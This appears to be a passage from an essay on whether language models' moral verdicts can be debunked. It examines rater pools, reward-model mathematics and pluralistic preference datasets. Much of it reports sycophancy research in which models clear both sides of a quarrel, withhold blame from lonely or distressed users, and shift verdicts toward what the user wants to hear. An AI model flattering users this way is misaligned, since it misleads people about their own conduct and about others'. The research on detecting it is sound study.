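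A reward model gives each response a score *r*. Training adjusts the scores so that, for any two responses *A* and *B*, the formula

P(rater prefers *A* to *B*) = σ(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))

fits the rankings as well as possible, where σ is the logistic function. Suppose *A* tells the user to keep quiet about the friend and *B* says to report him. If 60% of raters prefer *A*, the fitted difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

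Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more common. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* gives the ideal result as

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(β*r*(*y*))

where π₀(*y*) is the probability of response *y* before this training and β sets how strongly the training pursues reward. If the model starts out evenly divided and β is 5, the odds of *A* become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the model gives *A* 88% of the time. If only 40% of raters had preferred *A*, the figure would be 12%. Replacing a fifth of the raters could therefore reverse the model's usual verdict. Real training only approximates this result, and raters also respond to an answer's tone and length, but the example shows how a modest majority among raters can become a near-uniform verdict.

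### Forty contractors

OpenAI surveyed the InstructGPT contractors, and 19 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI's contractors for an earlier project tended to be white and American, so the make-up of the pool could change greatly between two projects at one company.

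Only about 1.1% of the training prompts for InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgement. That is roughly 365 out of 33,207, or about nine per contractor if they were divided evenly. Usually only one contractor compared the responses to a prompt, so the reward model's only direct evidence about informers could have been one person's opinion of them.

OpenAI also chose contractors partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, with a rough cutoff of 75%. A Bangladeshi contractor who passed may have ranked responses more like an OpenAI researcher than like the average Bangladeshi, so nationality alone is a poor guide to which responses the contractors favored.

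Within this screened pool, the choice of contractors seems to have mattered little. Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the ratings of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the remaining group. The gap could be larger on contested moral questions, which were rare in the data.

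### What developers disclose now

Such details are harder to find for current models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclose the sources of their human-generated data and the instructions they give to the people who produce it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the indicators also changed that year.

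According to Anthropic's *Model training notice*, human reviewers judge responses on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. But Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, gives the company no points for disclosing its main suppliers of human data, the instructions they receive, or where the workers live and what they earn. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the training text for Claude Opus 5 but does not describe the people who supplied it.

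Ordinary users can influence models too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that by January 2024, people in 193 countries could give OpenAI feedback. This doesn't show how much of the feedback OpenAI used, or which users gave it. Outsiders mostly have to experiment on open models to study the effect of raters.

### Differences between groups and within them

Two public datasets are useful for testing the influence of raters and their instructions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links ratings by 1,500 people from many countries to a profile of each rater. The raters received no guidelines on what makes a response good, which helps separate their values from the effect of instructions. *DICES Dataset* (2023) provides many safety ratings of each chatbot conversation, so researchers can see how opinion divides within groups as well as between them.

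Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, also tested how training on each group's ratings affects a model. They showed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany responses to prompts about gender, and asked them to rate qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness on a five-point scale. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

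These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably refer to the odds of a higher rating and not to points on the scale. If women call half of the responses toxic, odds that are 18% lower mean that men call 45% of them toxic. A standard approximation converts an odds ratio into Cohen's *d*:

*d* ≈ (√3/π) · ln(odds ratio)

The size of *d* is about 0.11 for the gender difference and 0.20 for the 44% difference. With two groups of equal size, the share of variation that lies between the groups is *d*²/(*d*² + 4), which is 1% for a *d* of 0.20.

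Raters within the same group disagreed a great deal. Their agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 within the political and ethnic groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Knowing that a rater is a woman therefore doesn't help much in predicting how she will rate a particular response.

A small difference between groups of raters can still affect a model, because individual quirks tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings, but a tendency the whole pool shares does not. Ali and colleagues trained seven models on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'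 ratings. Training on women's ratings led to toxicity scores 3.5 points lower than training on men's. However, GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores. If it rates emotional awareness more as the liberal raters do, it would give higher scores to models trained on their ratings.

The way the researchers combined ratings made a bigger difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the original model, while keeping only the majority's rating reduced it by 15.8, a gap more than twice that between men's and women's ratings. Using only responses on which everyone agreed reduced toxicity by 3.9 points, but this also discarded about 85% of the responses. A debunker who looks only at who the raters were could therefore miss a larger influence. Toxicity differs from wrongness, though, so the effects on moral verdicts could be larger or smaller.

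### Values that do not come from the raters

Two reward models can have different values even if the same people supplied their ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. When both scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across 54 similar prompts, Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement more than Gemma-based models did and favoured words about relationships less, with effect sizes (*d*) between 0.40 and 0.43.

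More preference data narrowed this gap, and in the researchers' own experiments, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that much training. The results for moral words are less clear. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty higher than Llama-based models did, both as answers to "the greatest thing ever" and as answers to "the worst thing ever". They may give such words higher scores in general, without rating loyalty as better.

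Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the opinions of different demographic groups. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, then measured how closely these matched people's answers, using a scale from 0 to 1. The match with PRISM participants overall ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, and the match varied more between models than between groups. But on American opinion surveys, the order of the groups from closest match to weakest tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, which is not what we would expect if they simply copied the opinions of a pool of graduate raters like OpenAI's.

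Part of this pattern could come from the method. If a reward model gives all the answers nearly the same score, its percentages will be nearly even, and it will seem to match any group whose members are evenly divided, even if it has learned none of their opinions.

### What the instructions reward

The same raters can reward different verdicts under different instructions. OpenAI told the contractors producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but reversed this priority for the final evaluations. Under the first instruction, a response that helps the user write a letter supporting the friend's padded claim might beat one that objects to the fraud, but under the second it would probably lose.

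Ouyang and colleagues also told contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. A model with the same training might also call an easy moral question difficult.

A model that rates responses may be given the developer's written principles, but it still has to interpret them. A principle about respecting privacy does not settle whether to keep a friend's fraud private, so the verdict may depend on the rating model's own dispositions, which also have a training history. Using more copies of the model does not necessarily help, because they may make the same errors. If three people each make the right choice 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, whereas three copies of a model that share every error are still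 right only 70% of the time.

Researchers can also ask a model to judge from the standpoint of different people. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) presents a dataset of 43,050 samples with demographic attributes and uses three models as raters. Using models is cheaper than recruiting people, but models often misdescribe what other people value, so their ratings cannot show what those people would have said.

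### Which influences are off track

A rater's age or country looks like a clear case of an off-track influence, because whether it is wrong to report the friend does not depend on the rater being 25 or living in Manila. Companies presumably choose where to recruit raters based more on wages and English fluency than on moral insight.

But a person's background can affect what they know, as Brinkerhoff says of social identity in general. Women may notice hostility towards women that men miss, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority when a text particularly affects that minority. Since raters in an unrepresentative pool may still be right, the debunker should look for cases where two groups disagree and neither is better placed to judge.

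Whether an instruction is off track depends on the reason for it. OpenAI told contractors to prefer responses that treat people with kindness and do not promote illegal activity. There are moral reasons for both requirements, so tracing a verdict to them does not debunk it. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, contractors also had to ask which response they would rather receive "from a customer assistant". This makes sense for a commercial product, but customers rarely want an assistant to tell them that they have behaved badly, even when they have. If raters followed the same guideline during training, it could make a model's verdicts lenient whether or not the person had behaved badly.

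A good reason for an instruction may not justify everything the instruction leads a model to do. For example, humility is appropriate when a question is hard, but that doesn't justify hedging about the pumpkin. Written principles can have the same problem, although publishing them at least lets outsiders examine the reasons behind them, and some of those reasons may support the resulting verdicts.

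### Widening the pool

Developers can consult more people about the principles or the responses. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave. Respondents' views largely agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guidelines for its models, and the company changed some of the guidelines in response to the disagreements. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as part of the document's continuing revision.

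Recruiting more raters may achieve little if the responses they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses to everyday requests, and some of these responses expressed contrasting values. For example, a person struggling with a loss could receive religious or secular comfort. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of human preferences.

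Researchers usually collect ratings on several responses drawn at random from one or more models. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses included one that expressed traditional values, so a rater who wanted such a response usually could not choose one. Likewise, if all four responses tell the user to have a quiet word with the friend, researchers cannot learn from the ratings that people in one country would rather report him.

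To fix this, the researchers asked one model for four responses "that represent diverse values", which raised the figure from 15% to 60%. Models trained on choices between these more varied responses learned traditional preferences much better than those trained on choices between PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models.

Zhang and colleagues then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can compare how different people chose between the same options. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing. A debunker can check whether those explanations mention anything morally relevant, though people may rationalize their choices, as Alice did with the men she dated. The training experiments show that models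 can learn a wider range of values from such data, but a developer still has to decide which of those values its chatbot should express.

### Retraining with different raters

To test whether a verdict depends on the raters, researchers could train one reward model on each group's ratings of the same responses, starting from the same base model. They would then calculate

Δ = *r*(keep quiet) − *r*(report)

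for each reward model. If Δ is positive for one group and negative for the other, the two groups reward opposite verdicts about the friend. Scoring answers is cheap, so the researchers would need to retrain the language model itself only for cases on which the reward models disagree.

Some difference in Δ will appear by chance. To measure it, the researchers should repeatedly divide all the raters at random into two groups of the same sizes as before and train a reward model on each group. If the random groups often differ in Δ as much as the Germans and Americans do, there is no good evidence that nationality explains the result. With only nine moral prompts per rater, the random differences could be very large.

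The same method works for the other influences. Researchers could give one group of raters instructions that include the comparison to a customer assistant, and give a similar group the same instructions without it. With automated raters, they could change the written principles and the rating model one at a time. In every version, some responses should recommend reporting the friend and others should recommend keeping quiet. The prompts should also leave out the user's own opinion, because raters may reward agreement with it.

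Finally, they should repeat the test with a second base model. If all the Llama-based reward models favour reporting the friend and all the Gemma-based ones favour keeping quiet, no matter who supplied the ratings, the verdict probably comes from the base model and not from the raters.

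## Testing whether the verdict seeks the user's approval

Suppose the person who reported the friend asks a model whether that was wrong, and the model answers that it was the honest thing to do. The friend then asks the same model about the report, and it answers that a real friend would have kept quiet. The model tells both users what they hoped to hear. This is approval-seeking, which the technical literature calls sycophancy.

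Seeking the user's approval is probably the strongest candidate for an off-track influence on a model's verdicts, because who is asking doesn't change who was in the wrong. Many debunking arguments need a disputed moral assumption, such as that loyalty to a friend carries no weight, but this one needs only the assumption that an act doesn't become right because the person who did it is asking. That assumption is about as safe as Vavova's assumption that a name doesn't make someone a better candidate for a job. An experimenter can also apply the counterfactual standard directly, without knowing which verdict is correct, by keeping the facts the same and changing the asker.

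If right and wrong depend on each person's values, both of the model's answers might be true. But the answer a user wants to hear is a poor guide to what that user values.

### Clearing both sides of a quarrel

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-known benchmark of approval-seeking in personal advice. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the poster in every case. The models offered emotional reassurance 50 percentage points more often than the human commenters did. In one example, a user had been pretending to a girlfriend to be broke and unemployed. GPT-4o cleared the user, citing "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

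You can reassure someone and still think they behaved badly, so an earlier version of the work, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), also asked eight models for one-word verdicts. On average, the models cleared 44% of the posters the forum had blamed. This doesn't establish that they were seeking approval, because they may have laxer standards than the forum. A low figure doesn't show independence either. Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared only 18% of the blamed posters, but it also blamed 47% of those the forum had cleared.

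To rule out a mere difference in standards, Cheng and colleagues added a flip test. They took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster, used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's side, and asked for a verdict on both versions. The score is the share of conflicts in which a model clears the narrator in both versions.

Suppose a model clears 80% of posters and 70% of their opponents. In 100 conflicts, it blames 20 posters and 30 opponents. Even if these all fall in different conflicts, only 50 conflicts contain someone it blamed, so it clears both sides in at least the other 50. In general,

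P(clears both) ≥ P(clears poster) + P(clears opponent) − 1

The models actually cleared both sides in 48% of conflicts on average. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B. A model that flipped a coin for each verdict would clear both sides in 25% of conflicts.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models and found that the result depends on how users access them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of conflicts through the programming interface (API), but in only 43% through the public chat website. ChatGPT-5.3 showed the opposite pattern, clearing both sides 24.2 percentage points more often on the website. Chance explains little of this, since 91.4% of conflicts gave the same result every time when Klem and Peters ran each one three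 times on the websites.

### Innocent reasons for clearing both sides

Sometimes neither side is at fault. In one of Klem and Peters' examples, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get mad at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the flipped version, the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out. Klem and Peters count "no" to both as approval-seeking, but the two questions concern different acts. A mother can be entitled to an evening off while her hungry teenager is entitled to be cross about it. The test allowed only two verdicts, so a model had no way to say that nobody had done wrong.

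The retold stories can also omit important details. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found this in 52% of them. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 points, though it remained substantial.

Cheng and colleagues report another result that counts against the simplest reading of their test. They rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel. The rate at which models cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and it rose from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. The rewriting should have made a large difference if the models were clearing both sides to please the user. They may instead be lenient with everybody, or accept whichever account they are given, which can be a mistake but isn't flattery. Possibly the models still treated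 the user as the person in the story. On a different set of questions, some models went on addressing the user as "you" after the rewriting.

The flip test therefore shows that many models' verdicts depend heavily on who tells the story, but it probably exaggerates how much of that dependence is approval-seeking.

### Changing only what the user wants to hear

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid this problem by leaving the story alone. They added a remark to each of 500 forum posts, suggesting that the poster was at fault or that the poster wasn't, and measured

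*S* = log₁₀ [P(blame | remark suggests fault) / P(blame | remark suggests innocence)]

A model that ignores the remark scores zero, and all six models scored above that. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, meaning it blamed the poster about 3.3 times as often when the remark suggested fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times as often. Remarks that expressed more certainty generally had a larger effect, although they added no facts.

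A defender could reply that the user's opinion is evidence, because the user was there and may know things that the story leaves out. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) supports a similar reading, treating approval-seeking as the visible part of a broader mechanism by which models update their beliefs. But people on both sides of a quarrel usually think they are in the right, so a user's belief in their own innocence is weak evidence of it. Sensible updating should also move a model towards correct answers more readily than towards incorrect ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that more capable models are more selective in this way on factual questions, but that on moral questions social pressure moved models almost equally towards correct and incorrect answers. This is close to the definition of an off-track influence, though the finding depends on the researchers' view of which moral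 answers were right.

### Judging an act and answering the person who did it

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared what models say about a person with what they say to that person. They first asked seven models to comment on "the narrator's actions" in 200 forum posts, wording the request five ways and taking the majority verdict. They then sent each post again, without any instruction, as if the user had written it.

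In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet and pushed the other jurors towards a conviction. The defendant got 18 years. A model asked to evaluate the narrator described a severe breach of duty, but when the user was the juror, it replied that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld its judgment from the user in 27.7% of the cases where it had blamed the narrator, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 46.3%. The other models fell in between. Shifts in the other direction were rare, but the samples were very small. Llama made one such shift in the 25 cases where it had cleared the narrator (4.0%), and Claude made none in its 12.

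Part of the gap may come from the missing instruction. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that models blame narrators much less when nobody asks for a verdict, and only the first of Li and colleagues' two conditions asked for an evaluation. Their second experiment avoids this flaw because it kept the post and the lack of instruction the same and varied only a note about how the user had been feeling. Compared with no note, models withheld blame 12.9 points more often on average when the note said the user was lonely, and 10.3 points more often when it said the user was distressed. Even a note about joy added 7.8 points, so some of the effect may come from mentioning feelings at all.

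A model has good reasons to speak gently to a lonely person, but loneliness doesn't make what that person did to someone else permissible. If the model softens only its tone and keeps its judgment, there is nothing to debunk. In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, the replies often omitted the judgment.

Other cues have similar effects. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, found that nine open models often became more affirming when users asked for reassurance and less affirming when users asked for an independent judgment. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) tested models on romantic conflicts told from both sides. Replies to the two sides differed modestly at first and more in follow-up turns, so a single-question test can miss much of the difference.

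An experimenter could test the verdict about the friend by writing one neutral account with the facts each side would mention, and always asking whether it was wrong to report. Only the last line would change, to say that the user is the person who reported, the friend, or a stranger to both. Suppose the model condemns the report 20% of the time when the user is the reporter, 80% when the user is the friend, and 60% when the user is a stranger. The 60-point difference between the reporter and the friend measures how much seeking the user's approval changes the verdict. The stranger's figure estimates how often the model would condemn the report without that influence, though its verdict may not be correct then either.

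### Whether preference training is to blame

Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that approval-seeking was widespread in commercial assistants. The usual explanation is that people like to be agreed with, so preference training teaches models to agree. Sharma and colleagues also found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities.

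In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on checkpoints of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. One benchmark challenges the model's correct answers to factual questions, another has users state opinions on politics and philosophy, and the third is taken from ELEPHANT. In all nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned checkpoint already had at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's score. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. The ELEPHANT score had already jumped during instruction tuning, for example from 47.5% to 74.5% in Tülu 3.

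The 92% figure may understate the importance of preference training. On the opinion benchmark, a model that ignored the user would score 50%. Tülu 3's score rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training, so instruction tuning had already produced about 83% of the final excess over 50%. But the same rise roughly doubled the odds, from 5.6:1 to 11.5:1. Doubling the odds from a starting score of 50% would have added 17 points instead of 7.

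Yang and colleagues' combined ELEPHANT score also leaves out the flip test. The score covers reassurance, vagueness and acceptance of the user's assumptions, which are not verdicts about who was in the wrong. Huang and Cai's study of moral cases fits Yang and colleagues' conclusion better, since it found that the overall tendency to give in is usually present even before instruction tuning.

Some of the evidence on the other side comes from OLMo 3, one of the same models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the model's agreement with users emerged during direct preference optimization. When the researchers trained the instruction-tuned checkpoint only to imitate the preferred responses, without contrasting them with rejected ones, agreement rose less than half as much. The two studies may disagree because they measure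 different kinds of agreement.

Even if a model learns to please users during instruction tuning, human preferences may still be the source. Yang and colleagues point out that developers generate much of the instruction data with commercial models, which have already had preference training. An assistant could have learned to please its users from the answers of an older assistant that learned to do so from raters.

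### What people reward

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the preferences directly. They point out that agreeing with a user is often right, so they had a model grade whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The table gives this difference in percentage points for three public datasets.

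| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is a preference for agreeing with users who are right. But in Chatbot Arena the preference is strongest on moral claims that the grader judged invalid, where agreement does the most harm. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred responses that pushed back on such claims. The last column relies on a model to classify moral claims as invalid, so it is less reliable than the others.

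The difference may arise because voters in Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions. Someone who asks whether they treated their sister badly, and then votes on the replies, has a personal stake in the verdict. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that preference data will reward agreement more when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. The three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

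Developers can also reward agreement without any human rater preferring it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an automated judge whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy or supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than when the criteria played those values down. After training, placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

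### How a weak preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira and colleagues work out when optimisation strengthens approval-seeking. As before, let *r* be the reward for a response and β the strength of the optimisation. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(β*r*) over the agreeing responses that the model would have given before this training, and *m*₀ the same average over the responses that correct the user. In the ideal case,

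new odds of agreeing = old odds × *m*₁/*m*₀

Training therefore amplifies agreement whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀, but it cannot create agreement in a model that never agrees, and it adds little in a model that almost always agrees. As with response-form biases, the largest changes in percentage points occur where the model was undecided before training.

This makes it less surprising that both explanations have support. Pretraining and instruction tuning set the old odds, and the preferences determine the factor that multiplies them.

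Strong optimisation can make a model more likely to flatter users even when flattery earns less reward on average. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0 and the tenth, a charming one, earns 3. The average reward for agreeing is then 0.3. If the model starts out equally likely to agree or correct, weak optimisation (β = 0.5) lowers the probability of agreement to 45%. Strong optimisation (β = 2) raises it to 85%, because each response is weighted by exp(β*r), where r is its reward, and this strongly favours the charming responses. A developer who checked only the average reward would have expected agreement to become less likely.

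Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of these questions, responses that endorsed the mistake received a higher average reward than responses that corrected it. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. The study didn't test moral questions, where a reward model has no settled answer to compare with the user's.

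The bias they describe favours whoever is asking, whichever side of the dispute that person is on. Balancing the opinions in the data would therefore not remove it. A dataset with as many prompts from people who reported a friend as from friends who were reported could still teach a model to tell each of them that they were right.

A debunker doesn't have to identify which training stage is responsible. If changing only the last line of the story reverses the verdict, the user's stake in the answer explains the reversal, whether the model learned to respond to that stake from raters, instruction data or polite conversation on the web. The stage matters more to someone who wants to correct the model.

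### Whose verdicts are in doubt

The argument applies most directly when a model clears someone who wants to be cleared. In *Social Sycophancy*, GPT-4o's one-word verdicts cleared 95% of the posters whom the forum had cleared and 52% of those it had blamed. If the forum was right and half of all posters are at fault, someone whom GPT-4o clears has a 65% chance of being innocent, which is not much better than the 50% they started with. Its verdicts are more reliable when it blames someone, who then has a 91% chance of being at fault.

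That asymmetry doesn't hold for every model. By the same calculation, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 75% of the time when it cleared someone and only 64% of the time when it condemned someone, because it blamed so many innocent people. The asymmetry also fails for users who already blame themselves. In Bhalla and Gligorić's experiment, a suggestion of fault made models more likely to find fault, so a guilt-ridden user who is told they behaved terribly may also be hearing their own opinion repeated.

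If the user is a stranger and the model doesn't know which verdict they would prefer, it can't be giving a verdict because they prefer it. That removes approval-seeking as a reason to distrust the verdict, but it doesn't give us a reason to trust it. When Li and colleagues asked for independent evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 blamed the narrator in 94% of the 200 posts and Qwen 2.5 7B in 58%. The two models must have disagreed about at least 72 posts, and one of them was wrong about each of those.

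A debunker might still argue that training that rewards a model for clearing the user could make it lenient with everyone, which would explain why rewriting stories in the third person changed so little. This is possible, but the debunker would need evidence that the leniency came from such training and not from, say, forgiving judgments in human writing. Claude's 94% suggests that at least one model is far from lenient when someone else is asking.

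General questions fall in between. A user who asks whether euthanasia is permissible isn't asking the model to judge anyone's conduct, but the model can still respond to an opinion the user has expressed, or to a stored profile from which it can infer one. However, *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions, so advice that doesn't follow the user's view may be following the model's.

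The user usually can't tell from one reply whether an acquittal is deserved or merely flattering, since both read the same. They can learn more by starting a new conversation without stored profiles and describing the quarrel as one between two strangers, including the other side's best points. If a model tells the reporter, the friend and a stranger that reporting was wrong, approval-seeking doesn't explain the verdict, and a debunker needs another explanation.

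## Looking for origins that support the verdict

Suppose the model tells the reporter, the friend and a stranger that reporting was wrong, and tests for skewed text and unusual raters find neither. The debunker may have missed an influence, or the verdict may have a good history. Perhaps the model condemns the report because many careful people thought about friendship and got it right. A debunker has to rule out this kind of history, called a vindicating genealogy, and anyone who wants to rely on the verdict needs evidence of one.

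### How philosophers vindicate human beliefs

Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), explains why people came to value truthfulness. He imagines a small community whose members see different things depending on where they are. They all do better if they pool what they know, so they need to form beliefs carefully and report them sincerely. If people were sincere only when it benefited them, nobody could rely on them, so the community needs them to value sincerity for its own sake. Learning this history gives you no reason to value truthfulness less, whereas learning about Joyce's pill makes you less confident that Napoleon lost. In *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), Matthieu Queloz develops this method of explaining ideas by the needs they serve.

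The main objection is that a useful belief can be false. Joyce also holds that moral judgement arose because it helped people cooperate, but draws a sceptical conclusion. Williams's story gives us a reason to keep a practice, which may be all that he and Queloz need, but it doesn't show any particular moral belief is true. With a language model, we also have to ask whom the practice serves. A habit of never taking sides may protect a company from complaints without helping a user who needs an answer.

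Third-factor explanations try to connect moral beliefs with moral truths even though neither causes the other. David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. He argues that natural selection favoured moral beliefs that promoted survival, so those beliefs tend to be true. Erik Wielenberg holds that anyone with certain mental capacities has moral rights, and that the same capacities allow people to believe they have rights, so anyone who can form the belief is correct. A developer could similarly argue that raters reward answers that benefit people, that benefiting people is good, and that training therefore pushes a model towards the truth.

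All three explanations assume the kind of moral claim that global debunkers ask us to set aside. They are also too easy to construct. If we had evolved like Street's lions, we could say that the triumph of the strongest family is good, that selection led us to value it, and that our approval of killing rivals' cubs is therefore accurate.

Over several centuries, many societies have moved towards liberal values, for example by abolishing slavery and giving women the vote. Michael Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people gradually recognised that these values are correct. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, replies that many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest, and that people find it easier to empathise with others as societies grow richer and less violent. Cofnas argues that we can explain our empathy-based beliefs by evolution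 without assuming that they are true, so the trend supports neither side.

Cofnas's reply depends heavily on this last step. Empathy could be how people notice that a slave's suffering matters, in which case more empathy would make their judgements more accurate. But if the reply works, it also applies to language models, because they learn mostly from recent text and so start at the liberal end of the trend.

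Most explanations that vindicate human beliefs are as speculative as the evolutionary ones, but researchers can test some of the proposed explanations of where a language model's verdicts come from.

### Arguments in the training text

Human writing contains moral arguments as well as gut reactions. One writer may call informers rats, while another argues that the insurer will barely notice the loss, that the friend could still repay it, and that a private conversation should come first. A model that learned its verdict from the second writer may have learned something about why reporting is wrong.

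Most tests can't show which writer a model learned from. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 68 tested the models' verdicts, but only 33 asked for justifications. Fifty-two compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowdworkers or experts. A model can match a crowd's opinions by learning either its arguments or its reactions.

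Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, examined the reasoning itself. They gave twelve published moral stories to six models and to non-philosophers, then had 590 other people compare pairs of answers. The judges considered how well each answer identified the relevant facts, weighed them, attached reasons to them, drew a conclusion and recognised what further information would help. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of these, even though the researchers had chosen the best of four to six human answers for each story. The largest advantage was modest, with GPT-4o beating the human answers at identifying relevant facts an estimated 58% of the time.

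A published story leaves out most of what the people in it would have seen, so its author has already largely decided what matters. In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models became significantly worse than people at finding them. That weakness may since have disappeared. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a newer test with 1,000 cases, in which irrelevant details and unrelated chat hardly affected which facts the models picked out.

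Researchers also disagree about how well models reason once they have the facts. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers wrote scoring criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether an answer considers a particular person's interests. When models wrote an analysis of each dilemma, even the best met about 60% to 75% of the criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that scoring the models this way is unfair, because the philosophers were listing everything an answer might mention while the models were writing an essay.

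Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write scoring criteria too. On 100 dilemmas, the criteria written by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, weighted by importance. Points that only the models raised outnumbered those that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar then judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After they had AI models rewrite those criteria, the average score for the models' original essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

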